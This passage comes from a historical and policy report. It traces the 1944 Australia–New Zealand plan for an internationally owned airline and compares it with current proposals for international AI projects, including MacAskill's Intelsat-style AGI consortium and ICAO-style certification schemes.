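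Australia made its own agreement with the United States, *Air Transport Services*, on 3 December 1946. The text defines a "National of Australia" to include the government, resident British subjects and Australian companies. Such a definition is useful where an airline's rights depend on who owns it, a condition the plan had been meant to remove. Drakeford's warning about delay had proved sounder than Berle's hope that an international body would gradually gain power, because within two years of Chicago national airlines and their governments had bilateral rights to defend.

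### What survived of the plan

The idea survived the Chicago vote. The New York Times had suggested afterward that a British Labour government might revive it, and Labour won power in July 1945. At the Montreal assembly, Sir Donald Banks, who led the British delegation, said his government considered an international organization that owned and operated trunk services the most effective way to develop them in an orderly manner. Until enough countries agreed, Britain would support a multilateral agreement on commercial rights. The Belgian chairman expressed similar views. Britain gave up very little by making its statement, because it had signed the Bermuda agreement only three months earlier.

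New Zealand's delegates had not expected to make progress on ownership at Montreal, but their chairman, Wilson, described the recognition of the proposals and the promise of further study as "marked progress". In 1947 the New Zealand government admitted that very few countries had supported the plan at Chicago, but promised to keep advocating it while cooperating in other useful measures.

The plan's clearest trace in the Convention is Article 55(d), which allows but does not require ICAO's Council to study "the international ownership and operation of international air services on trunk routes" and submit plans to the Assembly. The wording closely follows the New Zealand proposal, and the task is much like the one Hymans had tried to give the interim body.

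Articles 77 to 79 are more practical, though their connection to the plan is less certain. They let two or more states form a joint airline or pool their services, and let the Council suggest that they do so. States can take part directly or through airlines, including private ones. The Council also decides how the rules on the nationality of aircraft apply to an international operator, a legal problem that the Canberra clauses did not address. The articles make common ownership optional, whereas the plan would have required it on every trunk route. Commonwealth governments were already discussing joint operating organizations for their own routes in October 1944, so the articles had a use even for countries that rejected a world airline.

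British Commonwealth Pacific Airlines, founded in 1946, was a small example of such an organization. Australia owned half of it, New Zealand 30 per cent and Britain 20 per cent, and it flew from Sydney to San Francisco and Vancouver. It came from the fallback policy of Commonwealth services that the three governments had pursued at Montreal in December 1944. It had no world authority behind it. In May 1944 Evatt had predicted that free competition would virtually exclude Australia and New Zealand from overseas routes. The shared airline kept both countries on the Pacific route, where it flew American aircraft and competed with Pan American until Qantas took it over in 1954.

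## What the plan can and cannot teach about international AI

Soon after the Chicago Conference, internationalists turned from aeroplanes to atomic energy, and their ideas reached people who write about AI mainly through that later campaign.

### Who makes the comparison

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about technologies such as AI, because it was a rare case of great powers seriously discussing how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international organization control the raw materials for atomic energy and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, and by the end of the year the talks had failed. In a footnote, Zaidi and Dafoe add that efforts to control aviation "may be" the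 next best analogy. They cite Zaidi's 2011 article there but do not single out the 1944 plan.

Zaidi's book has even less about AI. Chesterman, reviewing it in *Silicon Sovereigns*, found the term "artificial intelligence" only once, on the last page. There Zaidi notes that AI, like aviation and atomic energy, could lead to economic growth, arms races and possibly human extinction. Zaidi's summary of the book on the Cambridge Blog does not mention AI.

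Other writers on AI have also made only light use of Zaidi's work. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, cites Zaidi's book in a footnote on interwar plans to internationalize air power. Trager describes these plans as one of the few early, broad-based calls to limit a technology because people thought it dangerous in itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites Zaidi's paper on the Baruch Plan. No one, including Zaidi, appears to have applied the 1944 plan itself to AI. The link is therefore indirect, and the comparisons with 1944 below are this report's inferences, not Zaidi's or those of the AI schemes' designers.

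Such comparisons can still be useful. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She argues that the technologies in an analogy need not be similar. Finding out why an old policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying on the outcome of a single case, since one large shock might have changed it, and recommend studying how the people involved made their decisions.

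On that advice, 1944 may be most useful as a contrast with 1946. At Chicago, Australia and New Zealand were weak countries proposing common ownership, and the United States, the dominant country, refused. Two years later the United States itself made such a proposal for nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused because, on one account that Hatz summarizes, it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. An international AI project would have to satisfy both the dominant country and its rival, or manage without one of them.

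### Ownership with an American majority

Twenty years after Chicago, the United States did agree to share ownership of a global network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the arrangement. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and manage a system of communications satellites. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the first agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European votes for those decisions. By 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent.

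The United States accepted international ownership in Intelsat in 1964, after refusing it for air routes in 1944, partly because it had a majority in Intelsat. It also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. In 1944, by contrast, Berle had wanted much the same thing as the American airlines. Intelsat's terms were also easier to accept, because members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their price and quality were competitive. Australia and New Zealand had asked for a "fair proportion" of the work without any such test.

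In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adapts Intelsat to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models. Those that refused would lose all trade in AI. The project would have much the same exclusive position as the air authority on its trunk routes, but with penalties that the Canberra clauses lacked. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) had already proposed a single international body for the most advanced research, with a global moratorium on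 unauthorized models.

The nine founders in MacAskill's plan are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. The other eight would share 15 per cent, an average of less than 2 per cent each. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 per cent for sale. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies can buy shares but cannot vote. The table shows what this means for the United States.

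| Decision rule | American position | Support needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision: more than half the votes | 52% | None |
| Major decision: two-thirds of the votes, counting all equity | 52% | 14.7 percentage points |
| The same, if companies hold the whole 23% and only voting shares count | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | None |
| Major decision: two-thirds of the founders | 1 of 9 | Five other founders |

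Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what values it follows, and when to deploy or release it. If all equity counts, the other founders' 15 per cent would be just enough for the United States to carry such a decision, but only if all eight agreed. If company shares are excluded, the United States might not need anyone else's votes. The requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree would then be the only real check, since any four founders could block a decision. MacAskill includes this requirement in the main proposal, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. For Australia or New Zealand, that omission would matter far more than another percentage point of equity. Under either version, the other members could never outvote the United States, because they have at most 48 per cent.

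MacAskill has given more thought than the Canberra ministers did to the risk of a member seizing the common property. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. Leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres. But half of the computing capacity would be in the United States, so the shutdown switches there would have to work even if the American government, which would control the sites, tried to block them.

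### Certification, and a coalition without the leaders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization modelled partly on ICAO, the aviation body that governments actually created. The organization would own nothing and would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own AI developers, and the organization would check whether the country's rules met an agreed minimum and whether the country could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

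Aviation safety works in a similar way. ICAO audits governments, but it cannot ground an airline. The American aviation regulator assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO's standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it does not. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. These penalties depend on each state's right to close its airspace, which also made common ownership attractive to small countries in 1944. International safety rules therefore get their force from the same national control of the air that stood in the way of an international airline.

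A certification scheme would leave the most powerful AI with whoever controls it now. Trager and colleagues deliberately excluded military AI because they expected progress there to be slower, and their scheme would not give countries without frontier developers any ownership of the technology. The scheme therefore also shares the Chicago settlement's weaknesses. Safety standards did little to stop governments from using airliners in war, and they did not secure New Zealand a place on the Pacific route.

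*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written from the position of countries that fear being left out. It proposes that "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone, build advanced models together without the United States or China. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or researchers, and work at a few central sites. Its precedents include CERN, Airbus and Intelsat. Hatz is one of the blueprint's 29 authors.

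The coalition would start far behind. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. In an October 2025 count of large computing clusters, the United States had nearly fourteen times as much capacity as the rest of the G7 combined. On the other hand, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers came from, or worked in, countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. But a competitive developer needs many such runs and experiments, and they concede that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

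The closest parallel in 1944 to the AI partnership is the Commonwealth corporation, to which Australia and New Zealand turned when they expected the great powers to refuse a world authority. Both promise smaller countries a service they help to control, but both depend on the United States, the country they want to be independent of. The shared Pacific airline relied on American aircraft and landing rights, and the AI partnership would run on chips that, in practice, American companies design and sell. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that middle powers already fear losing access to American computing power and models.

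An important difference is that the Pacific airline did not need better aircraft than Pan American, because an adequate service was enough to keep the two countries on the route. The blueprint's case for building new models, rather than using free ones, depends on staying at or near a frontier that moves every few months. The blueprint argues that even a partnership that fell short would train researchers, build infrastructure and strengthen its members' position in negotiations. The Commonwealth scheme was also meant to help in bargaining, but the Americans made their concessions on routes to Britain, which had landing sites to offer.

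### How well the analogy holds

Airliners and AI are both dual-use, but the danger arises differently. An airliner became a weapon when a government decided to use it as one, so taking it out of national ownership would have addressed the cause of the danger, at least in law. With AI, some of the danger comes from the system itself. Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents with AI are probably harder to manage than accidents with nuclear weapons, because AI systems are complex and adaptive. An international owner could build an unsafe system as easily as a national owner could. Common ownership might still allow developers more time, and MacAskill wants a monopoly partly so that the project could slow down or pause without a competitor overtaking it.

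The resemblance is closer on American dominance. In 1944 the United States had the aircraft but needed other countries' landing sites. Today it leads in AI but relies on chip-making machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. Forethought concludes that America's allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites. Aviation history suggests some caution, since the Americans could bargain for landing rights with one country at a time. MacAskill advises other democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, which is close to what the Australian government told Fraser in 1944. But China has no real counterpart in that story. Britain, America's main commercial rival in the air, had almost no new transport aircraft, whereas China has a large AI industry and could keep competing with any project it did not join.

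Aviation resembles AI more closely than atomic energy does in the role of private companies. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was still unclear. American airlines, like today's AI developers, were private businesses that saw a profitable market ahead and had influence in Washington. Drakeford's warning that airlines would become vested interests applies more strongly to AI companies, which already have customers and investors around the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes working with those interests by encouraging people in many countries to buy shares in the private companies that develop AGI. World Airways would have sold its stock to the public in the 1930s, but it would also have owned every transport aircraft. Shareholders in several competing AI companies would have much less control over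 the technology as a whole.

Drakeford also claimed that shared ownership would make supervision easier, which is plausible for whatever the common body owns. The air authority would have known where its own airliners were, and an AI project would know what it was training. Neither would automatically know what governments were doing elsewhere, and this is harder to find out for AI than for aviation. Airliners are large and use public airports, but inspectors who check an AI developer may need access to its most valuable secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to postpone the most powerful AI rather than own it, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information. Leicht thinks such access is currently politically too difficult for both the United States and China.

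The greatest difference is that software can be copied. A government that seized one of the authority's airliners would still have needed other countries' permission to fly it abroad, whereas a thief who copied the weights of an advanced model could run it wherever there were enough chips. Each country that joined the air authority would have added territory and airfields to its network, but a country that joins an AI project also adds people and sites from which the weights could leak. MacAskill lists this risk among the drawbacks of an international project compared with a purely American one. Chips and data centres are physical, so governments can control them somewhat as they control airfields, but this no longer restricts the model once somebody has copied it and found other chips.

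The delegates who considered the 1944 plan at Chicago also knew from the war what bombers could do to a city. Chesterman points out that there is no comparably visceral evidence of harm from AI. MacAskill answers that governments would behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that another country's AGI could leave them powerless. Perhaps they would, but urgency did not persuade the Americans to accept the plan in 1944. They too wanted to avoid another war, and they concluded that they needed a large aircraft industry of their own.

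### Objections, replies and the talks of late 2026

Chesterman has three further objections to modelling AI bodies on nuclear ones. First, nuclear energy involves particular techniques and scarce materials, but "AI" is a vague term for something with very wide uses. Second, states are unwilling to create an elaborate agency. The Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members adopted in 2024, did not even mention one. Third, organizations of states, such as the United Nations, are poorly suited to dealing directly with private companies, which develop most of the technology. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, adds that comparisons with decades-old organizations may underestimate how much global governance has changed, since states now often prefer to extend existing rules and institutions.

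Advocates of an international project have partial answers. They do not need to define AI in general, because a treaty can cover only training runs above a certain amount of computation, and MacAskill's draft would let the project revise that threshold as methods improve. MacAskill also argues for working out a good design now, in case political opinion shifts suddenly. The United States and its partners agreed on Intelsat within two years of the American law that authorized it, without any earlier talks with other countries. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances, though the support may be brief or cynical. But having a proposal ready in good time did not help Australia and New Zealand, because the Americans wanted something else.

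MacAskill proposes that a few governments bypass the United Nations, found the project themselves, and hire companies to do the work. The United States similarly kept the Intelsat talks among a small group to avoid Soviet delay and equal votes for every country. MacAskill's approach would probably be faster, but he admits that the founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. Australia and New Zealand feared this sort of arrangement in 1944, though they would be among the founders of this one.

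Governments have begun to discuss AI, but not joint ownership of it. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

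The companies have gone further, though only in proposals. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only with adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's suggested measure would be easy to game. Under such an agreement the companies would still own and run their systems, as the airlines did after the Chicago conference.
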